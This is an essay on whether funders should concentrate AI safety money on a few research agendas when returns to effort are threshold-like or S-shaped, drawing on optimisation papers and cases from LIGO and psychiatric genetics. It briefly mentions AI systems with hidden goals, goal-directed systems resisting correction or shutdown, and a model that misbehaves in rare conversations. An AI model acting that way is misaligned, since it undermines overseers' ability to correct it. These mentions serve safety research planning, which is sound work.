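# Threshold and S-shaped returns to research effort as a case for concentrating AI safety funding

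## The argument for concentrating AI safety funding

AI safety research is work on getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people intend, and on noticing in time when they do not. Much of it concerns systems more capable than the present ones, which might do severe and irreversible harm if they pursued goals that nobody meant to give them. The field has no agreed method. Researchers work on separate agendas, an agenda being a line of research with its own approach to making AI systems safe. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, is a catalogue of them. Three of its entries:

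- *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025): researchers use light tools for looking inside a model to tackle concrete problems, such as detecting hidden goals.
- *Inoculation prompting* (2025): developers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that mild misbehaviour does not grow into a general inclination to behave badly.
- Capability evaluations, under the heading *Evals* (2025): researchers build tests of whether a model has a certain capability or propensity.

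Many agendas address the same problem. *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas on specifying human values and 6 on the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist correction or shutdown. The catalogue's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the borders between agendas are a matter of judgement. For instance, they list tests of autonomy separately from tests of capability, but someone else might merge the two.

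No single funder controls all the money spent on AI safety. Outside the AI companies, much of it comes from charitable foundations, the largest of which in this field is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Smaller grantmaking funds, individual donors and government bodies also contribute, and the companies decide what their own safety staff work on.

Some people argue that a research agenda yields almost nothing until enough effort has gone into it. If that is right, a funder who gives a little to every agenda may end up with many unfinished attempts, and would do better to fund one or a few agendas properly.

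### Four shapes of return

Effort here means the money, researcher time and computing power that go into an agenda, measured in one unit. A returns curve gives the agenda's expected result, often its chance of success, for each amount of effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes a mathematical model by his colleague Max Dalton of how extra funding and people turn into progress on a safety problem.

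The figures in this table are hypothetical. Each is an agenda's chance of success, in per cent.

| Effort (units) | Concave | Convex | S-shaped | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 75 | 25 | 55 | 100 |
| 15 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table shows the total return. The average return is the total divided by the effort, and the marginal return is what the next unit of effort adds. An S-shaped agenda with 10 units of effort has a total return of 55 points, an average return of 5.5 points per unit, and a marginal return of 7 points for each of the next five units.

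Returns diminish on a concave curve, where each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, and increase on a convex curve. An S-shaped curve is convex at first and becomes concave at its inflection point, which is at about 10 units in the table. The average return peaks at 15 units, which is the agenda's efficient scale. A threshold curve is the extreme case, in which the agenda yields little or nothing until effort reaches a certain amount, and then the result jumps.

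Fixed costs support a milder version of the argument. A laboratory that must buy computers before it can run any experiments gets no results from that initial spending, and after that each experiment may cost the same as the last. The marginal return never rises once experiments begin, but the average return does, because the laboratory spreads the cost of the computers over more experiments.

Suppose a funder has 20 units and two identical agendas. If returns are concave, giving 10 units to each agenda produces 1.5 expected successes, and giving all 20 to one produces only 1. If returns are convex, splitting produces 0.5 and concentrating produces 1. If returns are S-shaped, the better choice depends on the size of the budget. With 20 units, splitting is slightly better, producing 1.1 expected successes compared with 1 from concentrating. With only 10 units, concentrating is much better,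 producing 0.55 compared with 0.2 from giving 5 units to each agenda.

### The general case

In 2022, Fin Moorhouse contrasted concave and convex giving, crediting many of the ideas to the philosopher Toby Ord. Moorhouse was writing about altruistic projects in general and did not focus on AI safety.

Moorhouse argued that where returns are concave, a donor can simply put each dollar wherever it will do the most good, and switch when another project becomes a better use of the next dollar. This spreads grants across projects. The donor doesn't need to think much about what other donors plan, and a small error in judging a project leads to only a small error in how much it receives.

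These conclusions change when returns are convex. Giving each dollar to the project where it does the most good can send the whole budget to the wrong place, because the best project may look worthless for its first million. A project worth funding at all is usually worth funding heavily, so a slight misjudgment about a borderline project leads to a large mistake. Donors also have reason to coordinate, since ten people who each pick a different project may achieve nothing between them. Gambling can make sense too, whereas a donor with concave returns should refuse even a fair bet. Moorhouse drew a curve on which twice the money did three times the good, and pointed out that a donor facing it should accept any double-or-nothing bet with better than a one-in-three chance of winning.

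He attached caveats to the argument that people who borrow it may leave out. He presumed that no project has increasing returns for ever, warned that a convex project does not automatically beat a concave one, and did not think that the overall curve for effective altruist giving was convex. For lumpy projects, he suggested estimating how much money each needs for a good chance at its best plausible outcome, funding the one with the highest expected result per dollar up to that amount, and repeating. He thought this procedure suited a donor whose budget was comfortably larger than the needs of a typical project, and it leaves such a donor with a short list of fully funded projects.

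### Thirty units and ten agendas

In the simplest version of the argument, a funder has 30 units of money and ten AI safety agendas to choose from, each with a threshold of 10 units below which it won't be solved. Splitting the money evenly gives each agenda 3 units and solves none of them, while fully funding three agendas solves those three.

Even here, the best choice is to fund three agendas rather than one. A funder who put all 30 units into a single agenda would solve it with the first 10 and waste the other 20. In this simple setting, the number of agendas to fund is the budget divided by the threshold, rounded down. That number is one only if the threshold is more than half the budget and no more than all of it, which here means above 15 units and up to 30. Anyone who wants the whole budget to go to one agenda needs a reason to think that the threshold in AI safety falls in this fairly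 narrow range, or that one agenda is far more promising than all the others.

The example has a good deal packed into it. Spelled out, the argument needs six premises.

1. An agenda's returns start near zero. Without this the argument does not begin. If the first units of effort were the most productive, as in the concave column of the table, ten small grants would beat three large ones.

2. The budget is small relative to the threshold. With 100 units a funder could carry all ten agendas to the threshold and would have no reason to choose. The budget can also be too small: with 9 units both plans achieve nothing, and the funder should save, or find partners. The case for concentrating lives between those two amounts.

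3. Funders know roughly where the threshold lies. If each agenda really needs 12 units, three grants of 10 solve nothing, while two grants of 15 would have solved two. If each needs only 6, the same money could have solved five. Not knowing the threshold also changes the shape of the expected returns, since an early unit of effort then has some chance of being the one that suffices.

4. Effort can be pooled. The example treats money and people as a liquid that a funder can pour from one agenda into another. Suppose instead that the 30 units are researchers, 3 units' worth trained in each agenda, and that anyone who changes agenda is half as productive. Then the funder can bring only one agenda to 10 units, where the simple sum promised three.

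5. The chosen agenda is not a dead end, meaning one that would fail however much effort it received. Say that seven of the ten are dead ends and nobody can tell which. A funder who backs one agenda at random fails 70% of the time. A funder who backs three has a 29% chance that all three are dead ends. The even split still solves nothing, so dead ends leave the case for narrowing from ten to three intact, and count heavily against narrowing from three to one.

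6. Other funders do not already cover it. If others have put 8 units into each of the ten agendas, a new donor can finish all ten with 2 units apiece and have 10 units left over, and spreading is plainly right. If others have fully funded the three agendas that the donor had in mind, another 30 units there add nothing.

Money and people are not interchangeable in the way the pooling premise requires, as defenders of the usual approach have said. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, someone from that organisation suggested measuring the effective resources on a problem as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Under that formula, quadrupling an agenda's funding without adding people only doubles its effective resources.

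### Who has applied it to AI safety

Nobody appears to have published these six premises together as an argument about AI safety agendas. The premises appear separately in existing work, but most of that work is about choosing between whole causes.

*A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020) argues that neglect can be a disadvantage as well as an advantage, because someone has to pay the set-up costs. Šimčikas had at first counted it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on issues such as baitfish and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Feng has since described plant-based and cultivated meat as having S-shaped returns, and worries that funders will leave that field just short of its tipping point.

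In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that early work on a new problem has increasing returns. If nobody had ever discussed the risks of AI and people suddenly noticed them, he said, they would have no idea what to do. He took this as a reason not to spread across too many causes, and to favour AI over a problem like great power war, because people had already built the infrastructure for AI work. Applied to research agendas, his remark may count against concentrating funding. A new agenda in an established field can draw on trained researchers, willing funders and published methods, so its threshold could be low.

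*Against neglectedness* comes closest to a threshold claim about AI safety itself. It describes "clustered value problems", which yield little or no good until someone puts all the parts together. One of its examples is friendly AI research (an older name for much of AI safety), on the assumption that any deviation from perfect programming might be catastrophic. But the example concerns the problem as a whole, and whether it supports concentration depends on how the agendas relate to each other. A funder can abandon most of them if they are alternative routes to the same goal, but if the value comes only when all of them are complete, abandoning seven of ten guarantees failure. The 30-unit example depends on the unstated assumption that the agendas are alternative routes, or at least that each is worth something alone.

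Forum discussion adds only hints of threshold returns. In one exchange on whether to fund safety research or try to slow AI research in general, a participant made the familiar low-hanging-fruit argument that early money does more than later money. Another replied that some search spaces have threshold effects and that AI is strange enough for the possibility to deserve thought, but gave no estimate of a threshold. Effective altruists still usually assume that returns diminish, roughly logarithmically.

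Proposals for very large safety projects pool people and equipment without settling on one approach. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and computing power to match the leading companies, where small specialised teams would each pursue their own ideas. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* sketches a concentrated effort that would begin only once a fairly small set of concepts and tools gives a broad roadmap. According to the essay, if the project started in conditions like those at the time of writing, "even very large sums of money would not suffice", because there was no common understanding. On this view, concentration comes after researchers have found the right agenda, which is little help to a funder who has to choose before then.

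Most people who write about the number of agendas want more of them. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) proposed for discussion that the field should run more lines of work in parallel. He argued that time may be too short for the existing teams to do everything in sequence, and that a field without an agreed paradigm needs more plans. He also wanted agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", so that a problem that defeats one does not defeat the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) describes a possible source of correlated failure. Researchers who assume that future systems will resemble current ones tend to favour experiments on current systems, while those who do not make this assumption have more reason to do theory. If the assumption is false, a funder's three experimental agendas may all fail together, and the 29%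 in the example above would be too low.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* similarly complains that the field has put "all our eggs in a few approach baskets". But it concedes that the field as a whole may not have the money or time to make many bets in the hope of a few hits. This concession is the budget premise, although the paper favors more agendas and proposes raising more funds or finding cheaper ways to get a similar effect.

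## How to divide a budget when returns are S-shaped

The example with thirty units and ten agendas used a threshold curve, in which returns jump suddenly. If research has anything like a threshold, returns probably rise more gradually, so we can no longer work out how many agendas to fund by dividing 30 by 10.

*Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) works out the best way to divide a budget for a funder who knows every project's returns curve and wants the largest sum of expected results. This aim assumes that each success has value regardless of what happens to the other projects, so the answers do not apply to a funder who needs only one agenda to succeed. It also assumes that the funder doesn't mind risk and values one certain success as much as a 50% chance of two. The paper's examples include vaccination, where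 the first few doses in a population do little to protect everyone else, and research and development, for which it cites data on firms' patents.

Bobtcheff and colleagues build on a 1974 paper by Ginsberg about firms with several plants. By their account, Ginsberg characterised the general solution using the average return, and showed that a funder with identical projects usually spreads its budget over more of them as the budget grows.

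### The efficient scale

Let b(x) be the expected result of putting x units into a project, with b(0) = 0. The average return is b(x)/x. On an S-shaped curve, the average rises throughout the convex part and for a while past the inflection point, because the marginal return is falling but still higher than the average. The average peaks where the two are equal. This value of x is the efficient scale. On a graph, it is where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve from above. *Maximizing the Ratio of a Generalized Sigmoid to its Argument* proves that every smooth S-shaped curve that levels off has exactly one such peak.

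If the budget, w, is no larger than the efficient scale of every project, the whole budget should go to the project that yields the most from w units. The journal article omits the short proof, but the 2007 working paper of the same title includes it. The proof starts with any division of the budget, with x₁ units for project 1, x₂ for project 2 and so on.

- Every project's average return is still rising at w, so a project with a smaller share has a lower average than it would have with everything: bᵢ(xᵢ)/xᵢ ≤ bᵢ(w)/w.
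- Call the best single project j. By definition, bᵢ(w)/w ≤ bⱼ(w)/w for every other project.
- Each project therefore contributes at most xᵢ × bⱼ(w)/w. The shares add up to w, so the total is at most bⱼ(w), which is what project j yields alone.

The proof does not use the inflection point. A funder can be well into diminishing returns on one agenda and still be right to give it the next unit. On the S-shaped curve in the earlier table, an agenda with 15 units is past its inflection point and yields 90 points, while splitting those units 10 and 5 between two agendas yields 65.

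The peak average return also limits what a larger budget can produce. No project yields more per unit than it does at its efficient scale, so w units can produce at most w times that peak average. In the same table, the peak is 6 points per unit, so 30 units can produce at most 180 points. Two agendas with 15 units each produce the full 180, three with 10 each produce 165, and six with 5 each produce only 60.

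The number of identical projects to fund is therefore roughly the budget divided by the efficient scale. On a threshold curve, the efficient scale is the threshold itself, so the calculation is the same as in the thirty-unit example. On smoother curves, the budget is rarely a whole number of efficient scales, and the funder has to round up or down. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that if all funded projects get equal shares, the switch from one project to two comes at a budget between one and two efficient scales, the switch from two to three comes between two and three, and so on. This means the rule is never off by more than one project.

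The case for concentration ends, however, once the budget can bring every project to its efficient scale. With ten agendas and an efficient scale of 15 units each, a funder with 150 units can bring all ten to their highest average return. Beyond that, every agenda is on the concave part of its curve, and the funder should give them equal shares, just as if returns had diminished from the start.

### Two identical projects

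The main worked example in the paper has two identical projects with the curve

b(x) = x² / (x² + 2(1 − x)²),

where one unit of effort completes a project. The inflection point is at 0.613 and the efficient scale at 0.816. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that one project should have everything up to a budget of 1, that both should have money but in unequal amounts between 1 and 1.225, and that equal shares are best above 1.225. Those cut-offs are theirs. The shares and totals below are fresh arithmetic from their formula.

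| Budget | Best division | Total result | Result of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 and 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 1.3 | 0.65 and 0.65 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Spreading the budget too early greatly reduces the result. With a budget of 0.6, equal shares produce only about a third of what is possible. The best division gives one project the whole budget up to 1, well past that project's efficient scale, because the extra money would add less in the other project. At a budget of 1, moving 0.1 units to the unfunded project would lower the first project's output by 0.024 and raise the second's by only 0.006.

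For budgets between 1 and 1.225, the first project's grant falls as the budget rises. When both projects have money, the best division makes their marginal returns equal, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money from one to the other. The first project, which has the larger grant, is on the concave part of its curve, and the second is on the convex part. If the budget grows slightly and the increase goes to the second project, that project's marginal return rises above the first's. The funder should then move money from the first project to the second until the first project's marginal return has risen to match. In the table, raising the budget from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the smaller grant by 0.25 and cuts the larger one by 0.15.

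With other curves, the first project's grant drops suddenly. If the marginal return falls after the inflection point exactly as steeply as it rose before, one project should get the whole budget until the budget reaches twice the inflection point. Above that, the two projects should get equal shares, so the first project loses half its grant. Equal shares start to beat a single project at a smaller budget if the marginal return falls faster than it rose, and at a larger budget if it falls more slowly, a case the paper calls "lifted up".

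A funder who followed this to the letter would sometimes tell a successful team that its grant must shrink because more money has come in. The model leaves out what that would cost in dismissed staff and broken commitments, and the gain from such fine tuning is tiny. Srivastava and Bullo, in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization* (2011), offer a shortcut for identical projects: for each number of projects m, work out the total from m equal shares, and pick the best m. They present it as exact. It isn't, since it leaves out the unequal divisions, but at a budget of 1.2 the shortcut gives 1.06 where the true best is 1.07. No funder knows an agenda's returns curve to within one per cent. (An exact and fast method also exists for curves that are symmetric about their inflection point, in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives* (2022).)

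### The curve for the whole budget

Even when each agenda has S-shaped returns, the budget as a whole does not. On the worked example's curve, 0.816 units produce 0.91 of a success, twice as much produces 1.82, and three times as much produces 2.72 if there is a third project to fund. These points lie on a straight line. At budgets in between, the total falls below the line by at most about 0.26 of a success.

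A funder whose budget is less than one agenda's efficient scale therefore faces steeply increasing returns, while a funder with twenty times that scale to spend and at least twenty good agendas faces nearly constant returns. Bobtcheff and colleagues find a similar pattern for lifted-up curves that meet a further condition on their shape. In their result, the highest total return is convex in the budget only up to the first project's inflection point, and concave afterwards except for a kink wherever the funder adds a project. Moorhouse doubted that the overall curve for effective altruist giving is convex, and the arithmetic supports his doubt even if every project has a threshold.

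The case for concentration depends on whose budget is being divided, because the same curves can make it best for a small donor to fund one agenda and for the whole field to fund all of them.

### Projects of different sizes

Dividing a budget is more complicated when the projects differ. Bobtcheff and colleagues compare a small project with a large one whose return curve has the same shape, but each stage of the large project costs twice as much and yields 1.8 times as much. The efficient scale is about 0.75 for the small project and about 1.5 for the large one, and at those scales the small project returns slightly more per unit spent. As the budget grows, the best division goes through five phases.

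| Budget | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.13 | Whole budget | Nothing |
| 1.13 to 1.24 | Less as the budget grows | More as the budget grows |
| 1.24 to 1.63 | Nothing | Whole budget |
| 1.63 to 1.71 | Back in, then less as the budget grows | A smaller grant than before, then more as the budget grows |
| Above 1.71 | More as the budget grows | More as the budget grows |

So a funder whose budget grows steadily starts with the small project, abandons it, and later takes it up again. Abandoning it is surprising, because the small project is the better buy. But with a budget of 1.5, the paper's formula gives a yield of 0.71 if everything goes to the large project and 0.62 if everything goes to the small one. Splitting the budget equally yields 0.69. The small project gets 0.75 units, which is its efficient scale, and yields 0.39, while the other 0.75 units take the large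 project only halfway to its efficient scale and yield 0.30. At a budget of 1.63 there is enough to run both tolerably, so the large project's grant drops abruptly from 1.63 to about 0.94 and the rest goes to the small project.

These stages are specific to these curves. Bobtcheff and colleagues say that almost anything can happen between the smallest budgets, where the small project gets the whole budget, and the largest, where both projects gain from each increase.

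One lesson does seem to carry over to AI safety. Concentrating funding need not mean backing the most ambitious agenda, although people who argue for concentration often have a grand project in mind. When the budget is below every project's efficient scale, the best choice is the project that yields the most from that budget, even if another would yield more once completed. Suppose one agenda needs 10 units of funding and is worth 10, and another needs 60 and is worth 120. The larger agenda returns twice as much per unit, but a funder with 30 units, no partners and no way of saving would get nothing from it and 10 from the smaller one. A set of tests for one dangerous capability might be a small agenda, and a complete account of what goes on inside a large network might be a very large one, though both are guesses.

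With many different projects, finding the best division exactly can be very hard. *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions* (Agrali and Geunes, 2009) shows that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in reasonable time. Funding the project with the highest value per unit first doesn't always work, because it can leave too little to complete another. Suppose a funder has 30 units and three agendas with thresholds: one needs 20 units and is worth 24, and the other two need 15 units each and are worth 16 each. The first has the highest value per unit, but funding it leaves 10 units, which can't complete either of the others, so the total value is 24. Funding the other two instead uses the whole budget and gives a total of 32.

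In practice the difficulty is much less serious than it sounds. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, replace the early part of each curve by a straight line from the origin to the efficient scale, as if a project earned its best average return from the first unit. All returns are then constant or diminishing, and the funder can spend each unit wherever it does most good:

1. Start with the project that has the highest peak average return, and fund it to its efficient scale.
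2. Keep going until its marginal return has fallen to the peak average of the next best project.
3. Start that one, and carry on in the same way until the money runs out.

This method can go wrong only by leaving the last project funded below its efficient scale, where the straight line overstates the real return. Udell and Boyd show that, when the budget is the only limit, the total loss is no more than the largest gap between any one project's curve and its line, however many projects there are. That loss is a concern for a funder with three agendas but hardly matters for one with fifty.

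Moorhouse's procedure for lumpy projects is a rougher version of the same thing. The solutions also tend to look alike. In one of Udell and Boyd's examples, a bidder divides a budget among 36 auction lots, where the chance of winning each lot is S-shaped in the bid. Nearly every lot gets either a bid on the concave part of its curve or no bid. This is perhaps the most usable result in this literature for research funders. If returns are S-shaped, a portfolio full of small grants that leave agendas on the convex part of their curves is almost certainly wrong, whatever the exact curves are.

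### One after another

The analysis so far assumes that all the effort is applied at once. But research takes years, and a field can finish one agenda before it starts the next. Suppose that 30 researchers have ten agendas to work on, each of which needs 30 researcher-years and yields nothing until it is complete. If three researchers work on each agenda, they finish all ten at the end of year 10. If all 30 work on one agenda at a time, they finish one every year, and still finish the tenth at the end of year 10.

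Working on the problems in turn delays none of the results and produces the early ones much sooner. If results are useful only when they arrive by the end of year 4, for example because much more capable AI systems arrive then, working in turn produces four useful results and working on everything at once produces none.

This is the efficient-scale rule again, with the deadline setting the budget. Thirty people working for four years supply 120 researcher-years, enough for four agendas at 30 each. A funder who knew the deadline could do just as well by picking four agendas on the first day and putting seven or eight people on each, since all four would finish at the end of year 4. Working on one agenda at a time is better when the deadline is uncertain. If it turns out to be year 3, the four parallel teams will have finished nothing, while the single large team will have three results. So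 the example is a strong argument against starting all ten agendas, but a weaker one for putting everyone on the same agenda.

If agendas are equally valuable but differ in size, the small ones should come first. Thirty people can finish a 10 researcher-year agenda in four months and a 50 researcher-year agenda in twenty. Both are complete after two years in either order, but starting with the small one gives the first result after four months instead of twenty.

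All this assumes that the 30 researchers can change agenda without any loss, and that thirty people work ten times as fast as three. *heSRPT* (Berg, Vesilo and Harchol-Balter, 2019) drops the second assumption in the same kind of problem for computer servers. It looks for the way to share servers among jobs of known size that minimizes the average completion time, when each extra server speeds a job up by less than the one before. The best policy still completes the jobs from smallest to largest, but it always gives every unfinished job some of the servers, because putting them all on one job wastes too much capacity.

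Suppose that the speed of work on an agenda grows with the square root of the number of people, and that a team of three still takes ten years. A team of 30 then takes a little over three years. If the deadline is year 4, putting all 30 people on one agenda at a time is still better, because it has produced one result and the ten small teams have produced none. By the end of year 10, it has produced three results, compared with ten from the small teams.

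The example also assumes that everyone knows how much work each agenda needs. If the true figure is 150 researcher-years rather than 30, neither plan has produced anything by the end of year 4.

The example also leaves out minimum durations. Adding people can't shorten some steps, because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If every agenda takes at least three years, a team of 30 working on one at a time will have one result by the end of year 4, while three teams of ten working on separate agendas will have three.

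## Why the first part of research effort may yield almost nothing

All the arithmetic on dividing a budget assumed the S-shape. Bobtcheff and colleagues defend it with the example that $100,000 has virtually no chance of producing a sophisticated invention. Few people would disagree, but the example doesn't explain what the next few hundred thousand dollars would change, which a funder needs to know. If an agenda needs one large machine, somebody has to pay for the whole machine, but if it needs a large amount of data, ten teams on separate grants may do as well as one big team, provided someone combines their results.

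Early effort might be unproductive for at least four reasons. The equipment may work only at full size, the effect may be too small to show up in a modest sample, success may require several steps in a row, or the early evidence may be too weak to change anyone's decision. Calculations below without a named source are illustrations.

### Equipment that works only at full size

Suppose every agenda must spend 5 units of funding on equipment before it produces anything, and each further unit produces one result. A funder with 30 units gets 25 results from one agenda, 15 from three agendas and none from ten. The average return per unit keeps rising as an agenda grows, so there is no efficient scale. The funder should stay with one agenda, however large the budget, until returns start to diminish.

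This argument for concentration holds only if the agendas can't share the equipment. Ten agendas that share one 5-unit facility produce 25 results between them, the same as one agenda would. Many AI safety agendas can use the same computing cluster in turn, so the cost of computers may be a good reason to set up shared facilities without much affecting how many agendas to fund.

Gravitational-wave detectors are one example. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space-time from violent events, such as the merger of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with two L-shaped detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana, each with arms four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm relative to the other. According to *GW150914* (Abbott, 2016), the first wave LIGO detected changed the distance between its mirrors by about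 one 200th of a proton's radius.

LIGO detected no gravitational waves in its early runs. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports on the 2009–2010 run, which LIGO shared with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The only convincing candidate was a fake signal, planted without the analysts' knowledge to test their methods. *Gravitational waves from compact binaries* (2011) also records no detections in earlier runs. After a major upgrade, LIGO began observing again in September 2015, and on 14 September it detected two merging black holes. According to Abbott, the old detectors would have missed that event.

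The upgrade made such a difference because the expected number of detectable events grows with the cube of the detector's range. A detector measures the height of the wave, which halves when the distance to the source doubles, so a detector with half the noise can register the same kind of event twice as far away. On a large enough scale, mergers happen fairly evenly throughout space, so the number within range depends on the volume of a sphere around the Earth. Doubling the range multiplies that volume, and the expected number of events, by 8. Tripling it multiplies them by 27, and a tenfold increase multiplies them by 1,000.

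*Gravitational wave astronomy* (2016) works this through for mergers of neutron stars, the dense remains of collapsed stars. The initial detectors had a range of about 16 megaparsecs (some 50 million light years), and astronomers expected one such merger within that range every 20 to 100 years. Increasing the range to 70 megaparsecs multiplies the volume searched by (70/16)³, or about 84, which raises the expected rate to roughly 0.8 to 4 a year. *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences* (2010) gives a likely rate of 40 detections of neutron-star mergers a year for the upgraded detectors at full sensitivity, compared with 0.02 for the initial ones. At 0.02 a year, ten years of observation have only an 18% chance of detecting even one merger.

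The United States' National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most of this. NSF's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)*, a budget document, puts the upgrade at $205 million and the gain in sensitivity at about a factor of eight. Because the volume of space the detectors can search grows with the cube of their sensitivity, that gain would multiply the expected rate of events by about 512. If the NSF had spent the same money on running the old detectors for longer, the expected number of events would have risen only in proportion to the time. For this reason, LIGO still gives priority to better performance over longer observing. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports 390 candidate events up to January 2025, 161 of them from less than ten months of observation.

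The expected number of events grows with the cube of range, but the returns to funding also depend on how range grows with spending. Returns increase only while range grows faster than the cube root of spending. If range grows with the square root of spending, for example, doubling the spending multiplies the expected events by about 2.8. If range grows only with the fourth root, doubling the spending multiplies them by about 1.7, so returns diminish.

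Ten small detectors would have been a poor substitute for one full-sized detector. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so a detector with 400-metre arms, and mirrors that shake just as much as those of the big one, would have a tenth of the range and cover a thousandth of the volume. Ten of these working separately would register 1% as many events as the full-sized detector. Combining their data would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of ten, which would raise the figure to about 3%.

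Somebody therefore had to build at full size, though one funder didn't have to pay for everything. The United Kingdom, Germany and Australia contributed components and services worth about $40 million to the upgrade. Patience was probably the more demanding requirement. According to LIGO's own timeline, the construction plan that the NSF's board approved in 1990 already provided for initial detectors followed by advanced ones, so the NSF committed itself 25 years before the first detection. By 2022 it had spent about $1.4 billion, according to a fact sheet from LIGO (2022). A project like this also remains hard to divide after it has succeeded. When the Trump administration proposed a budget that would have closed one of the two detectors, the opinion piece *We Just Discovered the Sounds of Spacetime. Let's Keep Listening* in Scientific American called abandoning half the project a gigantic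 waste. Two distant sites help researchers tell a real wave from local noise better than a single site does.

Two features of the case limit what an AI safety funder can learn from it. First, the early runs made no detections but were still useful, because engineers used the 2009–2010 run to test prototypes of the advanced technology. Second, physicists could calculate beforehand roughly what an upgrade would achieve. They expected between 0.4 and 400 neutron-star detections a year, and even the low end was twenty times the likely rate for the old detectors. It is hard to think of an AI safety agenda for which anyone could make a similar calculation.

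### Effects too small for the sample

Genetics has a threshold that comes from statistics. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of people who have a condition (the cases) with the DNA of people who don't (the controls), and look for variants that are more common among the cases. They test so many variants that the usual 5% false-positive rate would let too many through by chance, about 50,000 in a million independent tests. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which means the estimated difference between cases and controls must be at least 5.45 times its standard error.

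The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a study with nine times as many people has an expected test statistic three times as large. If a variant is real but so weak that the expected statistic in a first study is 2, a study nine times as large would raise it to 6.

| Sample, relative to the first study | Expected test statistic | Chance of passing 5.45 |
|---|---|---|
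| 1 | 2.0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7% |
| 9 | 6.0 | 71% |
| 16 | 8.0 | 99% |

This is an S-shaped curve with its inflection point at about seven times the original sample and its efficient scale at about ten. The curve starts flat because the standard is strict. With the ordinary cut-off of about 2, the first study would have had a 52% chance of finding the variant, and all later expansion could have added at most 48 percentage points.

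Rarity alone doesn't make early research yield almost nothing. Suppose an AI model misbehaves unmistakably in one conversation out of 10,000, and testers need to find only one instance. They have a 9.5% chance of finding one in 1,000 conversations, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000, so returns diminish from the first conversation. A research agenda has the kind of threshold the geneticists faced only if researchers have to distinguish a weak effect from noise and convince people who require strong evidence.

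The history of two disorders fits the calculation fairly well. A locus is a region of the genome that contains an associated variant.

| Disorder | Study | Cases | Loci or associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 2009, three consortia combined | 8,008 | 1 |
| Schizophrenia | 2011 | 9,394 | 7 |
| Schizophrenia | 2014 | 36,989 | 108 |
| Schizophrenia | 2022 | 76,755 | 287 |
| Depression | 2009–2013, nine studies | 353 to 9,240 | 0 |
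| Depression | 2015 | 5,303 | 2 |
| Depression | 2016 | 75,607 | 15 or 17 |
| Depression | 2025 | 688,808 | 697 |

The schizophrenia figures from 2011 onwards come from the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that pools genetic data. Its 2011 count also relied on a follow-up sample. For depression, the review *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* lists the studies up to 2016. It gives 17 loci for the 2016 study, while *Multiple measures of depression to enhance validity of major depressive disorder* gives 15. The last row is from *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations*.

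Levinson and colleagues (2014) asked why genetic studies of depression had found nothing, and described an inflection point in sample size that research on other disorders had already passed. According to *Genetics of Depression*, the number of associations should grow in proportion to the sample once it passes a critical size. Geneticists use "inflection point" to mean the point at which discoveries take off, which is closer to a threshold than to the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where returns begin to diminish. Between 2016 and 2025, depression researchers found roughly one association for every 900 extra cases, whereas the first 75,000 or so cases had produced 17 at most. The comparison is rough, since the studies also differed in their controls and in how they defined depression.

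The threshold was much higher for depression than for schizophrenia. With about 9,000 cases, schizophrenia researchers had found seven loci and depression researchers had found none. Depression is more common, less heritable and harder to define, so each variant makes a smaller difference between cases and controls. A funder who assumed that depression had the same threshold as schizophrenia would have given up on it too early.

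The threshold for depression was not fixed either. The 2015 study succeeded with far fewer cases than the largest study that failed. It recruited only Chinese women with recurrent depression that a health professional had diagnosed, which made the group much more uniform. At the other extreme, a study in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, counted as depressed anyone who had ever seen a doctor about "nerves, anxiety, tension or depression". It had 113,769 cases and found 14 loci. If a loose definition halves the apparent difference between cases and controls, a study needs four times as many people to compensate. Better measurement can therefore lower a threshold, and funding it may cost less than funding enough research to reach the original threshold.

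None of this required a single large funder. Suppose nine teams each have the first study's sample and an expected statistic of 2. If each team tests its own data against the cut-off, the chance that at least one of them finds the variant is about 0.25%. If they instead add their nine statistics and divide by the square root of nine, the expected value is 18/3, or 6, and the chance rises to 71%, the same as if one team had collected all the data.

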